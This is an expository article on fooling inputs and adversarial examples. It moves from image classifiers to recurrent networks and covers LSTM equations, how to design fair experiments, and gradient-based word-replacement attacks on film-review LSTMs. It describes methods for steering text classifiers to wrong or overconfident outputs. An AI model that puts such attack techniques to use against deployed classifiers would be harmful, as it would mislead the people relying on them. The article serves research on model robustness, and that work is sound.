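# Generating fooling inputs for recurrent neural networks: what changes when inputs are sequences

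## Fooling images, and what a recurrent network does differently

A fooling input is meaningless to people, but a machine-learning model classifies or answers it with high confidence. The best-known examples are images that three researchers produced in 2014. They resembled television static or abstract wallpaper, but a leading image classifier labelled them "robin", "armadillo" or "baseball" with more than 99% confidence. That classifier was a convolutional network, which applies the same local pattern detectors across the whole input at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a sound recording, step by step, and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. Whether recurrent networks fail in the same way is a separate question, and answering it takes different search methods, because words, unlike pixels, can't be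 changed by small amounts.

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l_1, …, l_K into probabilities,

p_k = exp(l_k) / (exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_K)),

and the model's confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. These probabilities always add up to one, so a network that knows only the ten digits has to divide its whole probability among ten digits, whatever picture it receives. It could still signal that a picture is no digit by dividing the probability evenly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take that even spread as the right response to what they call "rubbish class" examples, an older name for fooling inputs. A fooling input is a case where the even spread fails to appear.

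An adversarial example is a meaningful input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who took photographs that a network called AlexNet classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would give a photograph x some other label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its legal range.

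The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labels them "ostrich". A search for a fooling input has no original input to stay close to. It can start from a blank canvas or noise, and the goal is to find any input x that makes p(l | x) large. The formula doesn't include the condition that people should find the result meaningless, so somebody has to check that separately.

There is no sharp boundary between the two failures. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from a real picture and reverses the usual requirements, so that the change must be larger than a set size and the label must stay the same. As the change grows, the pictures become coloured noise, but the classifier keeps its original label at a confidence of almost 1.

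### How Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made their images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used two convolutional networks. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million training images. Their pretrained copy misclassified 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet sorts the handwritten digits of MNIST and misclassified 0.94% of them.

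Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, a search that alters candidates at random and keeps the ones that score best. It needs only the network's output scores. The version they chose, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, mutates it, runs the result through the network, and replaces the stored image for every class in which the new one scores higher. An image that was once the best "lizard" can therefore be an ancestor of the best image for another class. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) presents the method in general form, as a way to find the best solution at every point of a user-defined space, which here is the list of classes.

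Nguyen and two colleagues stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores each pixel as one number, or three for colour, and each number mutates independently. The search starts from random noise, alters 10% of the numbers at a time, and halves that rate every 1,000 generations. The indirect encoding stores a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing one weight in a CPPN alters many pixels together, and its functions, such as sines and Gaussians, tend to produce repetition and symmetry. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with CPPNs by selecting the ones they liked, and the researchers had hoped to get recognisable pictures too.

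On MNIST, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% by 200 generations with both encodings, although the images look nothing like handwritten digits. The CPPN images did share some features with the target digits. Images that LeNet labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and images it labelled 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

On ImageNet, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real test photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so a typical image from the indirect encoding scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph.

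Fooling images worked least well for dogs and cats, which make up more than a hundred ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have been harder to fool because it had seen many more pictures of these animals, or that the search may have been unable to raise the score of one breed without also raising the scores of similar breeds. If the second explanation is right, a classifier with only two classes, as in much work on the sentiment of reviews, should for that reason be easier to fool than AlexNet.

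Gradient ascent gave them a third method. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how a network's error depends on its weights, can also compute how the probability of a class depends on each pixel. The search then takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∇_x p(l | x),

where η is the step size. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise, this produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. When the researchers also shrank the pixel values a little at every step, the pictures became more recognisable and the average confidence slipped to 98.6%.

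Some evolved images also fooled networks that weren't used to evolve them. Two ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one. For two MNIST networks, the figure was 46.0%. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, on 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random labelling would give about 0.1%, so the networks share some of the features that evolution exploits. Shared high confidence was much less common, with only 6.1% of the images passed between the two same-architecture ImageNet networks scoring 99% on both.

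Many CPPN images repeat one motif many times. To test whether the repetition mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, and confidence fell slightly in many images. They conclude that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than an object's overall structure. Otherwise, a picture with far too many rows of remote-control buttons should score lower than one with a plausible number.

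### How unrecognisable, and how dated

People can recognise a few of these images and can sometimes guess the network's label for others. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a random alternative, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement where the task was harder. With all 48 labels on display, people matched the network on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance. In their own experiment with four plausible labels per image, agreement was 28.5%, against 25% by chance, and on the directly encoded MNIST images it did not differ from chance. People beat chance on the static evolved for ImageNet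 classes. Zhou and Firestone showed eight such images at once and asked which one matched a given label; Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people agreed with the network 29% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Some of the CPPN patterns have a colour or texture of the target class, and a few, such as the chain-link fence, depict it.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which compares all parts of its input with one another. *SPOOF* also tried a far simpler search of its own, which starts from a black canvas, changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. The larger budget in the table is 50,000 trials per class; the original settings amount to 2,000 for the indirect encoding and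 8,000 for the direct.

| Median confidence on ImageNet | Direct encoding | Indirect encoding | One pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2014 | 21.59% | 88.11% | – |
| AlexNet, 2025, original budget | 25.89% | 90.81% | – |
| AlexNet, 2025, larger budget | 99.91% | 99.15% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50, larger budget | 79.51% | 81.82% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16, larger budget | 99.49% | 92.41% | 99.61% |

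Direct encoding therefore did poorly in 2014 largely because the search stopped early. In work on sequences, researchers can just as easily mistake a failed search for a robust network. The single-pixel search altered less than 4% of the canvas, and retraining the classifiers on fooling images did not stop it. Models without a fixed list of classes can also be fooled. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single images that score highly against many unrelated captions in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

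### Why a classifier is confident far from its data

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of model they tested. A discriminative model learns p(y | X), the probability of a label y given an input X. Training leads it to draw boundaries between the classes, and those boundaries extend through the whole input space, including the vast parts with no training examples. The region the model labels "starfish" may be far larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy. The model can therefore label an input "starfish" with high confidence because it lies far from any boundary, even though it looks nothing like a starfish.

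A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, X), which also gives p(X), the likelihood of the input itself. The three researchers suggested that a low p(X) might expose a fooling image, but they left the idea untested because the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) later concluded that likelihoods alone cannot pick out inputs like the training set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) start from the finding that such models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data. They propose testing whether an input's likelihood is typical, and report that this catches several of the hard cases. The explanation of why discriminative models fail can still hold, but detecting fooling images takes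 more than a threshold on p(X).

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are confidently wrong on fooling images because they are built from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. A linear model scores an input x by a weighted sum w·x, which keeps growing as x moves further along w, so the model is most confident far from its training data. To test this explanation, they fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from a learned centre, made no such mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a single gradient step from random noise produced an image classified as the desired class 75.3% of the time. They called evolution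 "overkill" for generating fooling images, except perhaps on ImageNet, and the single-pixel search of Gupta and colleagues has since shown that it is largely unnecessary there too.

In these tests, anything above 50% counted as a success, a much lower bar than 99.99%. There is also evidence against the linear account where it was first applied, to adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the line from a normal image to its adversarial version and found more non-linearity there than in random directions. That counts against the idea that the network is linear around each image, but it doesn't apply to the noise results, which concern points far from any image.

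Goodfellow and colleagues describe the LSTM, a recurrent network, as one of the models deliberately designed to be close to linear. By their argument, it should be vulnerable to the same failure, though they did not test one.

### How a recurrent network reads

A network can only process text as numbers. The usual first step is to split the text into tokens, the discrete units of the sequence, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or, in genetics, DNA letters. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses a table with entries for 10,000 words, plus one for all other words, and each embedding has 128 numbers. A 71-word film review enters the network as 71 vectors, one after the other.

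The network keeps its summary of the text so far in a vector called the hidden state, h. At step t it combines the previous state with the embedding x_t of the current token:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t).

The function f and its weights are the same at every step, which is why one network can process sequences of any length. In the simplest recurrent network, f is a weighted sum followed by the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1:

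h_t = tanh(W x_t + R h_(t−1) + b).

W and R are matrices of learned weights and b is a vector of learned constants. Such networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the influence of early steps tends to fade or explode as it passes through the repeated update. The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, adds a second vector, the memory cell c, and gates that control what enters it, what stays and what leaves. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give the standard equations, here without the optional "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates:

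```
z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_(t−1) + b_z)     new content
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i h_(t−1) + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_(t−1) + b_f)        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o h_(t−1) + b_o)        output gate
c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_(t−1)             memory cell
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) has values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The forget gate f_t is a vector and is unrelated to the update function f above.) Where an entry of the forget gate is near 1 and the matching entry of the input gate is near 0, the cell keeps its old value almost unchanged. Where the forget gate is near 0 and the input gate is near 1, the new token overwrites that value. The output gate controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes h as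 the "fast" state, which changes completely at every step, and c as the "slow" one, which can hold information for longer. Greff and colleagues carried out 5,400 training runs on eight variants of this design and found none that improved on it significantly. They also found that the forget gate and the final tanh were its most critical parts.

To classify the sequence, the network computes the logits from a single vector s. This can be the last hidden state, s = h_T, where T is the sequence length. A bidirectional LSTM, which runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards, joins the final states of the two. The network can also average the hidden states over all steps, s = (h_1 + … + h_T)/T, as the review classifier of Papernot and colleagues does. Other designs take the largest value of each entry across all steps, or a weighted average with learned weights, known as attention. Averaging is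 an old method but is still used. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) compared it with two forms of attention in a bidirectional LSTM and kept it because it did at least as well.

The choice of readout affects which parts of an input influence the prediction. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) padded film reviews with random Wikipedia sentences. The performance of a bidirectional LSTM that used only its final states dropped most when the padding was on both sides of the review, because the network relied mainly on the words at the two ends. Padding also hurt averaging, but it affected attention and the largest-value readout much less.

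Under the linear account of fooling, a network's confidence can keep rising as a noise image moves farther from the data. In an LSTM, however, every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, as does every entry of s under any of these readouts. The final layer's weights therefore limit how large each logit can get, whatever the input. This limit alone offers little protection, because it must be high enough for the network to be confident about real sentences. A fooling sequence has to bring the hidden state into the region that real sentences reach, but by other means.

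### What changes when the input is a sequence

Moving from images to sequences changes the search in three ways. First, the input becomes discrete. Pixel values are whole numbers too, but grey level 128 is almost the same as grey level 129, whereas words 128 and 129 in a dictionary may have nothing in common. A gradient step on an embedding nearly always ends at a vector that belongs to no word. When Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples for their review classifier, they therefore had to look for a dictionary word in roughly the direction the gradient indicated. Replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" changed the label. On average they changed about nine words in a review of 71. An evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, but its smallest mutation still changes a whole token.

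Sequences also vary in length. AlexNet always takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels, so a search can change only the pixel values. A recurrent network accepts one word or thousands; the film reviews that Maini and colleagues selected averaged 240 words, and the longest had 2,470. Anyone searching for a fooling sequence has to fix its length or include length in the search, and high scores are hard to compare between long and short sequences.

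The evidence for a class, finally, has to pass through the hidden state. What a token contributes depends on the state it meets, because the gates respond to h_(t−1) as well as to x_t, so the same word can matter a great deal in one position and hardly at all in another. For a simple recurrent network that reads out its last state, the gradient for the token at step t is a long product,

∂h_T/∂x_t = (∂h_T/∂h_(T−1)) · … · (∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t) · (∂h_t/∂x_t),

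and an LSTM adds parallel paths through its memory cell. If most of the factors are small, little of the signal survives. Maini and colleagues measured this during training. When a bidirectional LSTM trained on 1,000 reviews had reached 95% accuracy on them, the gradient at the middle word was about 0.5% of the gradient at the end. A gradient search on such a network gets clear guidance about the outermost words and very little about the rest.

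## Designing a fair test: network, input and what counts as fooled

Suppose a search finds a meaningless picture that AlexNet labels "starfish" at 99% confidence, but the same amount of searching finds no meaningless sentence that an LSTM labels "positive" at 99%. AlexNet is convolutional and takes pixels as input, while the LSTM is recurrent and takes words. Either difference could explain the result, so it would not show that recurrent networks are harder to fool.

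Researchers can vary the network and the input separately, because neither kind of network is tied to one kind of input. Convolutional networks were designed for images, but *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) notes that they also work well on language, even with single characters as input. Recurrent networks can read sound, sensor signals and pictures. That gives four combinations:

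| | Continuous input | Discrete input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | AlexNet or LeNet reading pixels | A convolutional classifier reading words or characters |
| Recurrent network | An LSTM reading the rows of a picture, or sound | An LSTM reading film reviews |

Input is continuous here if a small change in a number makes only a small change in what it represents, as with grey levels in an image. A fair comparison changes either the network or the type of input and keeps the other fixed. The usual comparison, between an image classifier and an LSTM that reads text, changes both.

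Comparisons within a column are also easier to interpret because the same search can run on LeNet and on an LSTM that reads pixels. Switching from pixels to words changes the search too, so a lower success rate may reflect a weaker search.

### Digits read row by row

The cleanest control uses MNIST, the handwritten digits on which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune fooled LeNet. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which a recurrent network can read from top to bottom as a sequence of 28 rows, each a vector of 28 grey levels. The ten classes stay the same, and an evolutionary search could start from the same random noise and mutate the same 784 numbers at the same rate, so only the network that scores them would differ. The two networks can also be about equally accurate. In *testRNN*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM that read MNIST this way and classified 98.7% of the test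 digits correctly, against about 99.1% for LeNet.

Other reading orders allow further controls. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), the networks read a picture one pixel at a time, 784 in all, and classify it from the last hidden state. A gradient search has to pass gradients back through all 784 steps, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The same work also shuffles the pixels of every picture into the same random order. Neighbouring pixels then no longer follow one another in the sequence, so a fooling test on both versions could show how much the search depends on local patterns.

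Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the 2014 experiment on a recurrent network. Several groups have attacked recurrent networks that classify MNIST digits, but they altered real digits and mostly measured how many the network then misclassified.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, used a one-layer LSTM that classified 96.88% of test digits correctly. Their search does not aim at a particular wrong class. In an LSTM, the hidden state h_t tends to rise with the previous hidden state h_(t−1) and the memory cell c_t. RNN-Test picks a time step at random and changes the input along the gradient that increases

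h_(t−1) + c_t − h_t,

added up over the network's layers, which pushes the states away from their usual relationship. A second term favours states that earlier tests have not yet exercised. Starting from 500 real digits, the search produced 348 misclassified ones with one version of this second term and 279 with another, or 69.6% and 55.8%.

Guo and colleagues compare these rates with 1.3% and 3.15% for two versions of testRNN, Huang and colleagues' tool. The comparison makes RNN-Test look better than it should, because RNN-Test moves on to the next digit once it finds an error. Its rate is therefore a share of digits, while testRNN's rates are shares of 2,000 altered images. The two tools also ran on different LSTMs.

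Neither testRNN nor RNN-Test tested fooling inputs. testRNN excludes them because it accepts an altered image as a valid test only if the image lies within a set distance of the original digit. RNN-Test also makes small changes to real digits. To use it to search for fooling inputs, a researcher would have to start from noise or a blank image and replace its objective with the probability of a chosen digit.

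Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a simple recurrent network without gates. They computed the change to each row of a digit image as it arrived, using only that row and the current hidden state. Accuracy on 10,000 test digits fell from 96% to 61.34% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, to 29.76% at 0.1 and to 12.83% at 0.2. At 0.3 it was 10.29%, about the same as random guessing. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people easily read MNIST digits after changes of 0.25, so if the pixels here run from 0 to 1, as is usual, most of these pictures remain legible, which makes them adversarial examples. Deka and colleagues also attacked a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, which recognised six human activities from motion sensors. In their worked example, the network classified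 a recording as "standing" before the attack and "walking" after it, both with more than 99.99% confidence. Small changes to a continuous sequence can therefore move the hidden state to where the network is highly confident in a wrong class, at least when the attack starts from a real input.

*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) uses a much cruder alteration, adding the same constant to every value in the sequences of a single digit class. The constant goes up to 10, over a hundred times the size for which the method guarantees a stable classification. But a uniform shift preserves the contrast between ink and background, so this also tests how much a real digit can be altered before its label changes.

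Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, come closest to a test with nonsense inputs. They trained an LSTM and a GRU to read MNIST pixel by pixel, then distorted the test digits until accuracy was close to chance. They measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability and about 2.3 (using natural logarithms) when ten classes share it equally. With ordinary training, the average entropy was 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.36 for the GRU. For a single prediction, an entropy of 0.36 means a confidence of roughly 88% to 94%, so the GRU especially was far from the even spread appropriate for such inputs. The distortions were fixed in advance, and a search for the most misleading input would probably push confidence higher. The distorted digits also may not all have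 been nonsense, since a network can fail on a stretched digit that a person reads easily.

The results on altered digits can't replace the missing experiment, because a network that resists small changes to its input may still be fooled by unrecognisable images. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that an MNIST network defended against small changes still classified unrecognisable images with high certainty.

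### What 99% confidence requires

Another advantage of MNIST is that both networks choose among the same ten classes. If one network classified ImageNet images and the other classified film reviews, they would also differ in the number of classes, which affects confidence.

Suppose that one class has a logit higher than the others by a lead d, and that all the other logits are equal. With K classes, the softmax function gives the leading class the probability

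p = exp(d) / (exp(d) + K − 1),

and solving for the lead gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(K − 1).

Only the last term depends on the number of classes. For a confidence of 99%, the first term is ln 99, or about 4.6, and the last term is 0 for two classes and about 6.9 for 1,000.

| Number of classes | Lead for 50% | Lead for 99% | Lead for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
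| 10 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 16.1 |

A lead of 4.6 thus means 99% confidence in a choice between positive and negative, about 92% among ten digits and 9% among the classes of ImageNet. Text classifiers often have two or three classes, so a search can reach high confidence with a much smaller change in the logits. The 50% threshold that Goodfellow and colleagues used for MNIST and CIFAR-10 would be useless for two classes, since the predicted class always has at least half the probability.

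A real network's logits are not equal, and one other class with a high logit can reduce confidence more than hundreds with low ones. If the second-highest logit is only 2 below the highest, confidence can't exceed 88%, however low the rest are. Nguyen and colleagues may have had this problem with their dog breed classes.

The calculation also doesn't prove that a two-class network is easier to fool. A network with 1,000 classes needs large logit leads to classify real photographs confidently, and the large weights that produce those leads can also produce them for a fooling image. Doubling all of a network's logits would raise its confidence without changing any label. A fair comparison should therefore report the logit leads as well as the percentages, and compare both with the same network's results on real inputs.

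### Deciding whether an input has fooled the network

A network's confidence on real inputs is a better threshold than a round number such as 99%. Nguyen and colleagues compared the median confidence of their evolved images with that of real photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made such comparisons systematic in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They measured how often a randomly chosen real input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen abnormal one, where 50% means that confidence doesn't distinguish the two. Their MNIST network, which was neither convolutional nor recurrent, gave random noise from a normal distribution an average confidence of 91%, but a real digit still scored higher than a noise image in about 90% of pairs.

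A network can also stay confident on meaningful text that is unfamiliar to it. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a bidirectional LSTM on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. Its average confidence on blog posts was 93%, and when a newspaper word was paired with a blog word, it was more confident about the newspaper word only 61% of the time. Their two-class review classifier, which averaged word vectors, had an average confidence of 74% on the reviews it got wrong, so 75% on a nonsense sentence would be unremarkable. A reasonable threshold for each class is the network's median confidence on real test inputs that it classifies correctly. A fooling input above that threshold gets higher confidence than a typical real member of the class.

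A fair test needs a baseline of random sequences of the same length. The length has to match because a recurrent network's hidden state can depend on the number of steps as well as the content of the input. If an LSTM labels almost any string of 20 random words "negative" at 98%, finding a "negative" string at 99% shows very little. Networks do have such default classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed noise to their MNIST network, 45.3% of its confident mistakes were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, about half the mistakes were frogs, and airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks never appeared. Searching for fooling inputs in every class and reporting each class separately helps avoid counting one default answer as a general success.

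The random inputs should also be legal. Goodfellow and colleagues drew each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of such values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the samples were not possible images on the scale they used for MNIST. The choice of noise matters too. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network classified uniform noise with an average confidence of 83%, though its confidence was higher for the real digit in 99% of digit-noise pairs. For text, drawing words at random from the dictionary yields mostly rare words, while drawing them by frequency yields many copies of "the" and "of", so researchers should state which method they used. They should also give the baseline as many attempts as the search, for example by comparing an evolved sentence with the best of 50,000 random sentences rather than the average of 100.

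People then have to judge whether the input is meaningless, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. People easily beat chance at picking AlexNet's label when Zhou and Firestone paired it with a random one, but barely did so when Dujmović and colleagues offered four plausible labels. Dujmović and colleagues attribute the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. A sound check would therefore begin with an open question, such as "What, if anything, does this show?", before people see any labels. It would use all the inputs the search produced, or a random sample of them, mixed with real inputs to detect anyone who calls everything meaningless.

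A test with text should judge separately whether the input makes sense and which label people would give it. "Superb wonderful excellent superb" is not a sentence, but most people who had to call it positive or negative would call it positive. A network that labels it positive with 99% confidence is therefore giving the same answer as most people. A string of unrelated nouns that gets the same score is much better evidence of a failure.

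That difficulty comes from the task. When a network must choose between positive and negative, nonsense has no correct answer, and the network's only fault is failing to divide its probability evenly. A classifier that decides whether a sentence is grammatical should answer "no" to scrambled words. If it answers "yes" with high confidence, it is wrong, and people can confirm the error without guessing at a label. Only "yes" answers count as fooling in such a test, since a confident "no" is correct.

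An image classifier can have a similar way to answer "none of these". Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax layer of their MNIST network with ten separate outputs, each giving the probability that one particular digit was present, so that all ten could be low at once. The share of noise images that gave some digit a probability above one half fell from 98.35% to 68%, and the average confidence on those mistakes was still 87.9%. The forced choice explained well under half of the failure. If LeNet and the row-by-row LSTM both had such outputs, a confident answer on noise would clearly be an error, and the pictures and the search would stay the same.

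## Gradient search when the input must be made of words

The gradient search used for images works almost unchanged on a recurrent network that processes an image of a digit row by row. When the input is a sequence of words, backpropagation still gives gradients for the input, but the search must also end at words from the dictionary.

### Sending gradients back through the sequence

Backpropagation needs a computation without loops, but a recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into its own update. Unrolling removes the loop by writing out one copy of the update for each step. For a three-word input, this gives

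h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3).

Each copy has its own input, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for each word. Papernot and colleagues collect these gradients in the input Jacobian,

J[i, j] = ∂y_j / ∂x_i,

which measures how strongly output j responds to the input at step i. In their review classifier, each entry is itself a vector of 128 numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding.

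They also tried the method on a small recurrent network that turns one sequence of numbers into another. Its training data tied each output to an input one or two steps earlier. To change the outputs at steps 5 and 8 of one example, they looked for inputs with a large effect on those outputs and little effect on the rest, and mainly changed one number at step 4 and one at step 6. The Jacobian therefore reflected the delays built into the data. Such numbers aren't restricted to a dictionary, so the search could use the gradient directly.

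How much gradient reaches an early word depends on the readout. In a simple recurrent network with a single hidden number, each step back multiplies the gradient by (1 − h_t²)R. If R is 0.5, a word ten steps before the end receives at most about a thousandth of the gradient at the last state. Averaging the hidden states gives early words a shorter route:

∂s/∂x_t = (1/T) (∂h_t/∂x_t + ∂h_(t+1)/∂x_t + … + ∂h_T/∂x_t).

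The first term in the brackets passes through no later step, so it can't fade on the way.

The softmax function can also weaken the gradient. With two classes, the probability p of one class changes with the difference between the two logits at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only about 0.0001 at 99.99%. A search that follows the gradient of the probability therefore slows down as it succeeds, and barely moves if it starts where the network is confident of the other class. Papernot and colleagues avoid this problem by taking gradients before the softmax.

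### Two attacks on film reviews

To change the label of a review, Papernot and colleagues select one of its words and take the sign of each of the 128 numbers in that word's gradient. They search the dictionary for the word whose difference from the current one has the signs that should lower the current label's score. They replace the word and repeat with others until the label changes. The method ignores the size of each number in the gradient and doesn't check whether a replacement lowered the score.

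The attack changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews, with an average of 9.18 replacements each. The LSTM had classified all of them correctly before the attack, but its accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78.21%. The lack of a limit on replacements also contributed to the perfect success rate. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared several attacks that could change only a fixed number of words or characters. They rated the success of this method, applied to randomly chosen positions, as "low".

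*Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Stanford student project by Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, repeated the attack on an LSTM with 64 hidden units. Their network classified each review from its output at the last word, so they replaced the final words, up to 35 in a review of at most 250. They chose the dictionary word that lay farthest along the gradient direction instead of comparing signs. Accuracy was 82.24% on the full test set before the attack and 39.86% (116 of 291 reviews) on the subset they attacked. If the network was originally as accurate on this subset as on the full test set, the attack overturned about half of its correct answers.

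The replacements were often unintelligible. For example, "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry". The dictionary had 400,000 entries, far more than a film reviewer uses, so the search could choose words that rarely or never appeared in the LSTM's training data. Anderson and colleagues also reduced accuracy to 59.36% without gradients, by replacing the five most telling words of each review with words chosen from simple word counts.

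Both attacks show that a gradient can guide the choice of real-word replacements to push an LSTM's hidden state across the boundary between two classes. The "tsunga" example also shows that a few nonsense words can outweigh a word as clearly positive as "excellent". But both attacks began with real reviews and left most of the words in place, so they produced adversarial examples rather than fooling inputs. They also stopped once the label changed, so neither shows that such replacements can produce high confidence. A search for fooling inputs would have to start from random words and continue well after the label changes.

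### Embeddings, blends and real words

Such a search can take place in three spaces. The numbers in the table are for the dictionary and embeddings of Papernot and colleagues.

| Space | What the search adjusts at each position | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 128 unrestricted numbers | A vector that usually belongs to no word |
| Blends of tokens | 10,001 weights, none negative, adding up to 1 | A weighted average of word embeddings |
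| Real tokens | A choice among 10,001 entries | A sequence that somebody could type |

Every real token is a blend with a weight of 1 on one word and 0 on the others, and every blend is a vector in the embedding space. The highest score over all embeddings is therefore at least as high as the highest over blends, which is at least as high as the highest over real tokens. Searching either larger space is a relaxation of the real problem, so finding a high-scoring input there doesn't prove that a fooling sentence exists. Failing to find one doesn't rule out a fooling sentence either, because gradient ascent can stop at a local peak.

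Unrestricted vectors can activate a neuron much more strongly than real words can. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for inputs that strongly activate single neurons in BERT, a transformer. Unrestricted vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron. The vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as the embeddings of those words, so greater length doesn't explain the difference.

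The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest real word was 0.124, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most, so replacing the vector with its nearest word would nearly always miss the best one.

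Baeumel and colleagues conclude that researchers who consider only real words may misjudge what a neuron responds to. Fooling inputs, however, must be made of real words, because anyone who uses a text classifier through its normal interface can enter only text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, notes that an early attack on an LSTM was limited in this respect because it altered the embeddings but not the sentence.

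### Why projection fails

The simplest way to turn the result of a relaxed search into words is projection, which replaces each optimised vector with the nearest real token. This can fail even with a dictionary of three words. Let their embeddings be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and let the network's score for a one-word input be the product of its embedding's coordinates, x_1 times x_2. Every word has a zero coordinate, so every word scores 0. An equal blend of A and B, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.25. Its nearest words are A and B, and projecting to either one brings the score back to 0.

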